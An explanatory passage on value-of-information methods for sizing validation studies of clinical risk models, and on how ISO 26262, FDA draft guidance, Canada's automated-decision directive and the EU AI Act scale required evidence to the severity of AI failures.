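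A real trial can give the wrong answer. If it is right 90% of the time whether the alert helps or harms, a hospital that follows the result gains 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20, or 6.8 units. The trial adds 2.8 units a year, so it is worth running if it costs less than that. If the trial were right only 60% of the time, a bad result would be too weak to outweigh the hospital's initial belief. The hospital should then use the alert whatever the result, so the trial would be worth nothing.

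Sadatsafavi and colleagues apply this reasoning to the external validation of clinical models, with gains measured as net benefit (NB). They compare three policies, which are to treat no one, to treat the patients whom the model puts above the threshold, and to treat everyone. If E is an average over everything uncertain, and max picks the best policy, then

> expected value of perfect information = E[max NB] − max E[NB]
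>
> expected value of sample information = E[max E[NB | new data]] − max E[NB]

The term subtracted in both lines is the net benefit of choosing on current evidence. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average gain from learning the truth before choosing. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain from seeing the results of a study of a given size before choosing. No study can be worth more than the EVPI, so a study that costs more than the EVPI is not worth running.

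### Simulating a study before running it

The EVSI is hard to calculate directly because it averages over studies that nobody has run. Sadatsafavi's group therefore simulates them. For a yes-or-no outcome, their fastest algorithm describes current knowledge of the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity with beta distributions, which work like counts of cases. For example, an expert who puts the prevalence at 30%, and is about as sure as if they had seen ten patients, has a distribution equivalent to three patients with the condition and seven without. The algorithm has six steps:

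1. Draw a prevalence, a sensitivity and a specificity at random from these distributions, and treat them as the truth.
2. Calculate the net benefit of each policy under that truth, and record the highest.
3. Simulate a study of *N* patients under that truth, by drawing how many have the condition, how many of those the model flags, and how many of the others it correctly leaves unflagged.
4. Add the simulated results to the existing evidence, and choose the policy that now looks best.
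5. Record the net benefit that this policy has under the truth drawn at the start.
6. Repeat with a new truth, a million times in the published example.

The average of the figures from step 2 is the net benefit with perfect information, and the average from step 5 is the net benefit with the study. Subtracting the average net benefit of the policy that looks best today from the first average gives the EVPI, and subtracting it from the second gives the EVSI. Step 5 uses the true net benefit because chance can make a poor policy look good in a study, and patients then experience its real effects.

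### The heart-attack example

The example model predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The researchers built it on 17,796 patients from outside the United States in a trial of clot-dissolving drugs, then supposed they had data on only 500 of the trial's 23,034 American patients. Patients whose predicted risk of death was above 2% would receive more aggressive treatment. At that threshold, identifying one patient who will die is worth 49 unnecessary treatments.

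Of the 500 patients, 43 died. The model gave 149 patients a risk below 2%, and two of them died. Compared with treating everyone, using the model would have avoided 147 unnecessary treatments but missed two deaths. At that threshold, avoiding 147 unnecessary treatments is worth three true positives, so the net gain is one true positive in 500 decisions. One more missed death would have cancelled it, so the data from these 500 patients do not clearly show whether using the model is better than treating everyone.

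The researchers estimated that perfect information would be worth 0.00125 net true positives per decision, or about 1,004 net true positives a year across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States. A study of 1,000 more patients would capture about 806 of these, and there is little left to gain beyond 4,000 patients. A true positive here is a patient whom doctors correctly identify as likely to die. Aggressive treatment may not save that patient, so these figures don't measure lives saved.

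At thresholds of 5% and 10%, the estimated value of perfect information is zero. The model's error rates are still uncertain at these thresholds, but treating everyone and treating no one are both much worse than using the model. At 10%, nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one true positive. Treating all 500 patients would gain 43 true positives and lose the equivalent of about 51, so it would be worse than treating no one. A model that ranks patients reasonably well easily beats both policies, and hardly any plausible error rates would reverse that. At 2%, treating everyone gains 43 true positives and loses the equivalent of only about 9, so using the model and treating everyone give similar results.

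A value of zero means that validating the model on more patients from the same population would not change the decision to use it. The model may still be inaccurate.

The estimate at 2% depends heavily on what the analysts assume before seeing data. They started from a flat prior, which treats every possible sensitivity as equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one detected and one missed death to the counts, and it cuts the model's estimated lead over treating everyone from 0.0020 to about 0.0002 per decision. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, analysed a nearly identical example without the flat prior. They estimated a 24% chance that treating everyone was the best policy, and a value of perfect information of 0.0005 per decision, or 400 true positives a year. The missed death added by the flat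 prior therefore explains most of the difference between 400 and 1,004.

### Why the best sample size grows with the square root of the stakes

A larger study is worthwhile as long as each extra case adds more value than it costs. To find the best size, suppose the study informs a choice between two actions, such as using a model and treating everyone, and let θ be the true difference in their net benefit. Losses are linear, so choosing the wrong action loses |θ| of net benefit per decision. Current beliefs about θ follow a normal distribution, and every test case costs the same.

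After *n* cases, the random error in the estimate of θ is proportional to 1/√*n*. The study is likely to favour the wrong action only if θ is within about this error of zero. The probability that θ is that close to zero and the loss from a wrong choice when it is both shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. The value still missing after a large study is the expected loss from a wrong choice, which is the product of the two, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

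The algebra is simplest when the two actions look equally good beforehand. If the existing evidence is worth *n*₀ cases, then

> share of the EVPI captured = √(*n* / (*n* + *n*₀)) ≈ 1 − *n*₀ / (2*n*)

where the approximation holds when *n* is much larger than *n*₀. The heart-attack example nearly fits this description, because the flat prior leaves the model and treating everyone almost level. With 500 patients already observed and 1,000 more to come, the formula gives 82%, close to the 80% that the simulation found.

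Let *V* be the value of perfect information over all the decisions that the study will guide, and *c* the cost of a test case in the same unit. The best study minimises the sum of the value still missing and the cost of testing:

> *V* × *n*₀ / (2*n*) + *c* × *n*

This sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

> best *n* = √(*V* × *n*₀ / (2*c*))

*V* grows in proportion to the number of decisions and the harm at stake in each, so a hundredfold increase in either raises the best number of test cases only tenfold. Suppose enrolling 100 heart-attack patients in a study is worthwhile only if it gains at least one true positive. The best study then has about 5,000 patients if its results guide treatment for one year, and about 10,000 if they guide it for four.

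The formula applies when all the harms grow together. If misses become more harmful but false alarms do not, the balance between the two actions also changes. Treating everyone might then become clearly the best policy, which would make testing the model less valuable.

Researchers have found the same relationship in other fields. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, proved that the best trial size grows with the square root of the number of patients who stand to benefit, for many kinds of outcome and measures of gain. In one of their examples, the best trial has 111 patients for a population of about 3,000, and 704 for a population of a little over 100,000. The trial becomes only about six times as large when the population becomes more than 30 times as large.

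Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, derive a similar formula for companies that try two versions of an email or web page on some customers and then give everyone else the better one. The cost of testing comes from the customers who receive the worse version during the test. Feit and Berman note that the usual sample-size formulas ignore the number of people affected, so the resulting sample size can exceed the whole customer list.

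### The best decision and proof of compliance

Under a fixed risk budget, an error that was ten times as harmful required ten times as many test cases. The table compares this linear growth with square-root growth, both starting from 300 cases.

| Harm per error | Cases for the highest expected benefit | Failure-free cases to show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
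| 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |

The numbers differ because some rules aim to maximise expected benefit and others to demonstrate compliance. Maximising expected benefit allows some wrong choices, since most of them occur when the options are almost equally good and little is lost. To demonstrate compliance, testers must rule out any failure rate above a limit, whatever the tests cost, and that limit gets stricter as the harm rises.

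A trial designed for the highest expected benefit can therefore fail to meet the usual standards of evidence. In another example from Stallard and colleagues, a near-optimal trial with 102 patients would have a 39% chance of recommending a treatment that only just broke even. Confirmatory trials usually limit this kind of error to 2.5%. The high rate makes sense for someone who cares only about expected benefit, because adopting a break-even treatment has the same expected benefit as rejecting it.

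Pearce, Hee and colleagues (2018), in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, compared the two approaches for severe haemophilia A, a rare bleeding disorder. They assumed that 4,000 patients would need treatment over 20 years and that one in five would join the trial while it ran. The trial with the highest expected benefit, $141 million, had 46 patients. A conventional design needed 268 patients and had an expected benefit of $109 million. Part of the difference comes from delay, because 1,340 patients would need treatment before the larger trial could finish, leaving fewer to benefit from its result.

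Despite such gains in efficiency, a developer must still meet any limit that protects other people. A car company might conclude that more testing is not worth its cost, but pedestrians could still reasonably demand proof that its cars meet the permitted failure rate. Where such a limit exists, the developer must test at least enough cases to show compliance, and can use the value of information to help decide whether to test more. Where there is no limit, as when a hospital chooses between two acceptable policies, the value of information alone can determine the size of the study.

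### Bayesian sample-size planning

Medical researchers usually plan a validation study around precision. They assume values for measures such as the c-statistic, then choose a sample large enough to estimate each with a confidence interval of a given width. This requires them to assume the performance that the study is supposed to measure. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, replace each assumed value with a distribution and simulate many possible studies. Planners can then choose a sample size by any of several rules:

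- Expected precision requires the average width of the interval to meet a target.
- Assurance requires a high chance, such as 90%, that the interval will be no wider than the target.
- Optimality assurance requires a high chance that the study will identify the policy that is truly best.
- The expected net benefit of sampling is the number of decisions multiplied by the EVSI, minus the cost of recruiting the patients. The best sample size is the one that maximises it.

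The researchers tried the framework on ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts which hospital patients with Covid-19 will need ventilation or critical care, or will die. They assumed London had played no part in developing the model, and used results from eight other UK regions to plan a study there. The table gives how many patients each aim requires.

| Aim of the study | Conventional method | Bayesian method, 90% assurance |
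|---|---|---|
| Estimate the c-statistic (interval width 0.10) | 359 | 399 |
| Estimate the ratio of observed to expected cases (width 0.22) | 425 | 522 |
| Estimate the calibration slope (width 0.30) | 1,056 | 1,181 |
| Identify the best policy at a 20% threshold | – | 306 |

If the study has to meet every aim, the calibration slope, which indicates whether predictions are too extreme or too moderate, determines its sample size. But increasing the sample from 522 patients to 1,181 brings an expected gain in net benefit of only 8.8%. The researchers therefore recommend 522, which is reasonable if doctors will only compare the prediction with a threshold. Doctors who discuss exact risks with patients might have good reason to want the larger study.

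The researchers did not apply the last rule in the list to this case because it requires a number for how the effort of recruiting a patient compares with the benefit of a correct decision, and few planners have one. Decision-theoretic methods for choosing a trial's size have existed for decades, but Stallard's group says researchers have very rarely used them.

The framework also follows the common practice of judging a model by the new study alone, which discards the earlier evidence used to plan that study. In the London example, the earlier evidence about prevalence was worth as much as observing 281 patients. Someone who ignores such evidence may make a worse choice after a small study than they would have made without the study.

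### Unrepresentative samples

Like the rule of three, these calculations assume that the test cases represent the cases the model will meet in use. If a biased sample makes a model look better than it is, the remaining shortfall in value levels off instead of continuing to shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, because a larger sample cannot remove the bias.

Analysts can allow for differences between places by starting with wider distributions. In the Covid-19 example, the average difference between observed and predicted risk across regions had a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.09. For a single new region, the interval was about −0.25 to 0.24. The researchers used the wider interval for London, which is correct if London differs from the other regions no more than they differ from one another. If London might differ more, data from a few hundred patients there would probably be worth more than data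 from thousands elsewhere.

The same caution applies to an EVPI of zero. At a threshold of 10%, data from more patients like those in the heart-attack trial would not have changed the decision, but a hospital with older patients or different treatments could still learn something important from its own records.

### Catastrophic and poorly known losses

The value of information is hard to estimate when most of the expected harm comes from a rare disaster. If a hidden fault would cause a billion units of harm, the expected harm is 1,000 units when the chance of the fault is one in a million, and 100,000 units when it is one in 10,000. Analysts may have no evidence to choose between these probabilities, even though the choice changes the expected harm a hundredfold.

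Simulation can also understate the risk of errors that nobody has seen yet. Sadatsafavi and colleagues (2022) simulated what the truth might be by resampling the patients they had observed. None of those with a predicted risk below 1% had died, so no resampled dataset could contain a death that the model missed at that threshold. The estimated value of perfect information at 1% rose when the sample grew from 250 to 500 patients, although more evidence should normally reduce it. A flat prior avoids this problem by allowing for some missed deaths, but it can largely determine the result when there are few data.

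An affordable test may be worth almost nothing, even when perfect information about a disaster would be extremely valuable. For example, if a fault appears once in a million cases, a thousand tests without a failure would hardly change anyone's decision about it. That is a good reason not to spend money on those tests, but it doesn't justify ignoring the fault.

The usual calculation also assumes that the decision-maker is risk-neutral, so losing one life for certain counts the same as a one in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 lives. Many people would pay more to avoid the second risk, and an analysis based on average harm leaves out that preference unless someone adds it.

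### Who bears the harm and who pays for the test

The value of a study depends on whose losses are counted. Pearce and colleagues assume a decision-maker who represents society, while Feit and Berman maximise a company's profit. If a company pays for all the testing but bears only 1% of the harm from errors, under the square-root formula it would run only a tenth of the tests that would be best for society. Liability for the full harm would give it a reason to run the rest.

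Adding up benefits can also cause a small group's interests to be ignored. Suppose a model clearly helps 98% of patients but may harm the other 2%. If the hospital must use the model for everyone or no one, no result from the small group will change its decision, so studying that group has no value. If the hospital could treat the group differently, the same study might be very valuable. The 2025 framework lets planners do the calculations separately for each group and set a precision target for each. The right target depends on how much inequality people are willing to accept, so a value-of-information calculation cannot determine it.

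### Deterrence and trust

A developer who knows that an independent laboratory will test a product has a reason to find and fix faults first. If the laboratory then finds nothing wrong, its test changes no decision about whether to use the product, so the standard calculation gives the test no value. Cancelling such tests because they never find anything could remove the incentive that made the products safe. An analyst could include this effect, but would have to estimate how much worse the products would have been if developers had not expected a test.

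The standard calculation also assumes that, without a study, people would adopt whichever policy looks best on current evidence. Sadatsafavi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that people may refuse to use a model that nobody has validated locally, however good it looks. In that case, the study should be compared with what they would do without the model.

This can change the result considerably. In the 2022 version of the heart-attack example, using the model was expected to gain 0.0020 net true positives per decision over treating everyone, and perfect information added another 0.0005. If doctors would treat everyone until they had seen a convincing study, perfect information would be worth the sum, 0.0025 per decision. That is about 2,000 net true positives a year, five times the 400 from the standard calculation.

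## How standards and laws tie evidence to severity

Regulators and standards bodies sort uses into severity classes, based mainly on the worst credible consequence of a failure, and decide in advance what evidence each class requires. They rarely ask a developer for an expected cost or a value-of-information estimate, which depend on figures that a company can adjust and an inspector can hardly check. Classes are coarser than these estimates, but people who disagree about whether a death counts as 10,000 or 100,000 units of harm can still agree that it belongs in the top class.

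### ISO 26262 step by step

ISO 26262 is the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers first list hazardous events, each of which combines a malfunction with a driving situation. They then rate every event on three scales, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes:

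- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (the situation almost never arises) to E4 (it arises very frequently).
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, and is worse the harder it is for an average driver in a fit condition to avoid the harm.

The ratings determine the event's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which engineers can find by adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower, or any rating is zero, the event gets no level and ordinary quality management is enough.

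Adding the ratings is roughly equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, because one step on the E or C scale is worth very roughly a factor of ten. According to the standard's guidance, E3 means that the car spends 1% to 10% of its operating time in the situation, and E4 means more than 10%. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers would avoid the harm, and C2 means that at least 90% would. Like expected cost, the sum reflects how bad the harm is, how often the situation arises and how likely it is that nobody prevents the harm.

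The table classifies two failures of a car's camera. The exposure ratings, E3 for parking and E4 for city streets, follow a simple baseline in *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on this kind of analysis. The other ratings are illustrative.

| | Parking display goes blank while the driver reverses | Frozen picture hides a pedestrian from a self-driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1, minor injuries | S3, death |
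| Exposure | E3, parking | E4, city streets |
| Controllability | C1, the driver can stop and look around | C3, nobody can react in time |
| Sum | 5 | 10 |
| Result | No level | ASIL D |

Engineers assign the level to each event, so one camera can have several levels. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists outages of front or rear cameras under ASIL B. For example, a rear camera outage with a child behind the car would be ASIL B if engineers rated it S3, E3 and C2. A frozen picture could warrant a worse controllability rating than a blank screen, because the driver may not notice the fault.

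A controllability rating can also hide an optimistic assumption about people. The operator of Uber's test car was inattentive. If an analyst had assumed an attentive operator and so rated a failure to detect a pedestrian C2 instead of C3, the level would have fallen from D to C.

Engineers write a safety goal for each event that has a level, and every technical requirement derived from that goal inherits the level. The standard then recommends or requires more methods as the level rises:

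- For handling software errors, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reports that the standard highly recommends only graceful degradation at ASIL C, meaning that the system keeps working in a reduced form. At ASIL D it adds independent parallel redundancy, in which separate channels do the same job.
- For software tests, the standard highly recommends running every statement of the program at ASIL A. From ASIL B it highly recommends running every branch, and at ASIL D also showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.
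- For random hardware faults, the target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours at ASIL B and C, and fewer than one in 100 million at ASIL D.
- At ASIL D, the people who assess safety must be independent of the department that did the work.

The number of test cases doesn't rise tenfold with each level, though it would under a fixed risk budget. Engineers calculate the hardware figures from the known failure rates of components. They can't do the same for software, and testing it for long enough is impractical, as Butler and Finelli showed. The standard therefore sets no failure rate for software and instead requires evidence of careful work. Such evidence is a reasonable substitute if careful methods lead to fewer dangerous faults, but the level alone doesn't show how often the finished software will fail.

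### When no part is broken

A camera and its software can work as designed and still miss a pedestrian. The software in the Tempe crash also followed its design. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and nearly the same code runs whatever the picture contains. Testers could therefore run every statement of the program with a handful of pictures and learn almost nothing about whether it recognises people in snow.

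ISO 21448 was written for hazards from "correct but inadequate function", as *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts it. ISO 26262 does not cover these hazards well because it is a fault-oriented standard, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains. Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and test the system in them. They also have to search for dangerous conditions that nobody has listed yet, and continue that work after release.

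ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers define the range of inputs the system must handle and derive safety requirements from that range, the system's functions and any weaknesses found in operation. They also check the quality and coverage of the training and test data, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes. If the defined inputs include snow, a dataset with hardly any snow does not meet the requirements, even if the system performs well on average.

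The standards that apply depend on the system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines software that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. This software uses no complex sensors, so ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are enough. A system that recognises pedestrians from camera images also needs ISO 21448.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify an acceptable miss rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the standard for assuming that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. Existing standards do not supply those targets for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over, so the carmaker still has to set a risk budget and work out what error rates it allows.

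### The FDA's two factors

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposes a framework for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Companies rate model influence and decision consequence separately, then combine them into a model risk. Model influence is how much a decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be, taking its probability into account.

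The draft illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so patients in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours. The company now wants to use a model to decide which patients can go home. The model would be the only basis for that decision, and a patient wrongly sent home might not get treatment in time. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the model risk is high.

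A model inspects pictures of every vial of Drug B to check that it contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high here too. But staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch before release. This makes the model's influence low and its risk medium.

A company with a high-risk model should meet stricter performance criteria and may have to give the FDA full details of the model and its data. For some low-risk models, the FDA may ask for very little. Because the draft ties the risk rating to a particular role, the same model could be high-risk in one trial and low-risk in another.

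The framework was still a draft at the end of June 2026, according to the FDA web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In July, the FDA's drug centre added to its plans a different AI document on software assurance in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. High-level departures have made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*.

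Medical devices, such as software that reads scans, have separate rules. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. The paper proposes a similar pair of factors, which Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) summarises as how independently the device acts and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. Nobody can test every possible conversation with a device, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials. Developers would test a device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then confirm its performance in realistic clinical conditions. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the law firm Covington (2026) considers many important questions about the risk framework unresolved.

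In the vial example, a human check lowers the model's risk class. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose assessing risk in a stricter order for AI agents that carry out several steps of drug development on their own. A company would first rate the risk by what the agent could do if all its safeguards failed. Human review would then count as a safeguard that the company has to test, and it could reduce only the remaining risk, not the first rating. The proposal draws on interviews with 18 experts and four example workflows, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents harm.

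The order matters most when nobody knows how well the check works, because a check of unknown quality is a poor reason to ask for less evidence about the model. A manufacturer can establish the accuracy of a physical test, such as measuring a sample of vials, but the test of the Police National Database did not measure the accuracy of the staff who review face matches.

### Canada's four impact levels

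Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a permit. A department answers a questionnaire about the system and receives a score as a percentage of the maximum. Each quarter of the scale is one impact level, from Level I (lowest) to Level IV (highest).

The levels describe effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment by their size, duration and reversibility. Level I effects are brief and reversible, while Level IV effects are irreversible and perpetual.

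Departments must test their data for unintended bias at every level. At Levels II and III, they also need a review by at least one outside expert or body, and at Level IV by at least two. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

Safeguards can lower a system's impact score. If a department's answers about its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the department may deduct 15% from the score. A system that scored 55% would then fall from Level III to Level II, so by documenting enough other safeguards, the department could drop one of the strongest, the requirement that a person make the final decision.

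### The EU's high-risk class

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four tiers: banned, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Cars also fall under Annex I, but the Act leaves their detailed requirements to the law on vehicle approval.

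*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides the main duties for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. Article 10 requires training and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". It also requires developers to look for biases and to state what they assume the data measure. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which developers must declare in the instructions for use.

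The Act does not specify an appropriate error rate for each use, so developers have to work one out from the consequences of errors. Technical standards that might help were unfinished when Schnitzer's group wrote. Only a minority of the 87 requirements concern problems specific to AI, such as incomplete data. Most require developers to set up a process or produce documents. These requirements can help an inspector find a poor test, but a developer could complete much of the paperwork without learning how often the system fails.

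As of late 2026, no developer yet had to meet these requirements. They were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 to the products in Annex I. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

The table compares the four schemes.

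| Scheme | What sets the class | What the highest class requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and controllability of each hazardous event | Redundancy, the most thorough software tests and independent assessment |
| FDA draft | Influence of the model and consequence of a wrong decision | The strictest performance criteria and full documentation |
| Canada's directive | Questionnaire score, including how long effects last and whether they are reversible | Two outside reviews, a human decision and Treasury Board approval |
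| EU AI Act | The type of product or use (the highest class that is still legal) | Representative data, declared accuracy, risk management and human oversight |

### Proportionate tests for general-purpose models

All four schemes depend on the developer knowing what the system is for. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can write poems, summarise medical records or look for weaknesses in software. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced of these models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public. The Act does not specify how much evaluation is enough.

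Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, allows a public body to impose a burden only if the measure is suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., *Science*, February 2026) applies the principle to model evaluations in three steps.

1. An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about a particular risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in what a model can do, relate closely to the risk and follow good measurement practice.
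2. It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model.
3. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the information. This depends on the model's risk and on the size and capacity of its provider.

The paper applies these steps to the risk that a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software. HonestCyberEval needs few resources and shows the model the section of code that contains a planted weakness. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest range of real weaknesses and appears to need the most resources. All three can pass the necessity test, because each provides a level of information that neither of the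 others can provide with less burden.

A regulator could therefore start with the cheap test and require a more demanding one only if the result is worrying or unclear. Suppose the cheap test costs 1 unit and the demanding one 20, and 70% of models fail the cheap test so badly that they need no further testing. The average cost is then 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units instead of 20. The saving is justified only if dangerous models rarely fail the cheap test. That is plausible for HonestCyberEval, because a model that cannot exploit a weakness after being shown where it is will probably not find one unaided.

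The step of balancing information against burden is much less developed. Mougan and colleagues call it an open challenge and offer no common unit for the two. Value-of-information analysis has one but works poorly for rare disasters. Mougan and colleagues instead give considerable weight to precaution, so that evaluators continue until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

The paper may influence what regulators ask for, because several of its authors work at the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. They wrote in a personal capacity, and the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) states that the paper does not represent the office's views.

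### Validating again where the stakes arise

Even well-chosen evaluations cover only the risks that someone thought to test. OpenAI could measure how often Whisper invents text in many kinds of recording, but it could not know which clinics would use the model, what their microphones would pick up or whether doctors would check the notes. Without this information, a provider cannot work out how much harm an error would do, so anyone who puts the model to a serious use has to validate it again.

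The FDA is considering a system in which the developer of a general-purpose model would file information about it with the agency, and medical device makers could refer to that file. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

A good test of one claim about an AI system only partly supports a different claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The system agreed closely with ophthalmologists on past images, which is good evidence that it can detect the disease in such images. That agreement doesn't settle whether a particular clinic should use the system to decide who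 needs treatment, because the clinic's patients and image quality may differ.

Under one proposal, institutions would state exactly which claim they rely on and what evidence supports it. If the evidence falls short, the institution would have to narrow the use, collect more evidence or stop relying on the claim. A clinic with little evidence about Whisper could let doctors use its output as a rough draft while they still remember the consultation, but not as a finished record.

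Repeated validation is expensive, and the people who must do it often know least about the model. The FDA's discussion paper lists device makers' limited knowledge of other companies' models as a risk of generative AI. The provider could sensibly test what stays the same across uses, such as how the model responds to silence, while the clinic tests what depends on its own patients, equipment and staff. The clinic's test can be smaller if it can rely on the provider's results, which is a good reason to require providers to share them.

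### Do AI medical devices get the evidence their risks call for?

Nearly all AI medical devices on the US market got there through 510(k) clearance. This route requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not to test it prospectively on patients. A device that could delay the diagnosis of a stroke may therefore reach hospitals without a clinical trial.

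Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared through the same route.

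Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled that other devices had (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Among recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for devices tested on past data and 2.0 for those tested in prospective trials. These averages don't show that prospective trials did better than tests on past data.

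The study does not prove that missing validation caused the recalls. The researchers relied on public summaries, and a company may have run tests that its summary omits. They also did not adjust for how many units of each device were in use. Users have more chances to discover a fault in a popular device, which might help explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

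A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), found weaker evidence of the same link. It followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled. At any given time after authorisation, devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies. The 95% interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with a difference as large as the one Lee's group found.

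Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a harmless labelling mistake can lead to one and a dangerous error may go unnoticed. The studies do show that many devices reached the market without public evidence of clinical testing, so a hospital cannot assume from clearance alone that anyone has tested a device on patients. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data.

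### Incentives to claim a low class

A company that classifies its own product can save money by choosing a low class. Under ISO 26262, reducing the controllability rating from C3 to C2 can lower the classification from ASIL D to ASIL C. The standard then no longer highly recommends parallel redundancy, a feature that could add to the cost of every car.

Such a change can be hard to challenge, because each rating involves judgement, and an inspector could not rely on a current language model to find the ratings that are too low. In the *SAFARI* benchmark, the best language model scored only 0.261 out of 1 for assigning the right level, on a measure that gives every level equal weight. A simple set of fixed rules scored 0.171. These scores do not measure how often human experts disagree.

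Rule-makers limit the problem in several ways. ISO 26262 requires engineers to classify hazards conservatively, and *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes a catalogue from the German car industry that gives exposure ratings for typical situations. Controllability ratings leave more room for optimism because they depend on how people would react to a failure that may never have happened. Canada requires departments to publish their assessments so that outsiders can dispute the answers.

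The most direct remedy is an independent review of the risk class. If only products in high-risk classes receive outside scrutiny, a company that underrates its product also avoids the people most likely to notice. ISO 26262 therefore requires an independent review of the hazard ratings, whatever level they produce. The FDA's draft encourages companies to discuss model risk with the agency before they start collecting evidence.

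### Jumps between classes and the size of a fleet

Similar systems can face very different rules if they fall on either side of a boundary between risk classes. In Canada, a system that scores 50% can make final decisions by itself, but one that scores 51% cannot. The jump is larger under the AI Act, where a high-risk system must meet 87 requirements and a minimal-risk system almost none. This gives developers near a boundary a strong reason to change how they describe a product instead of making the product safer.

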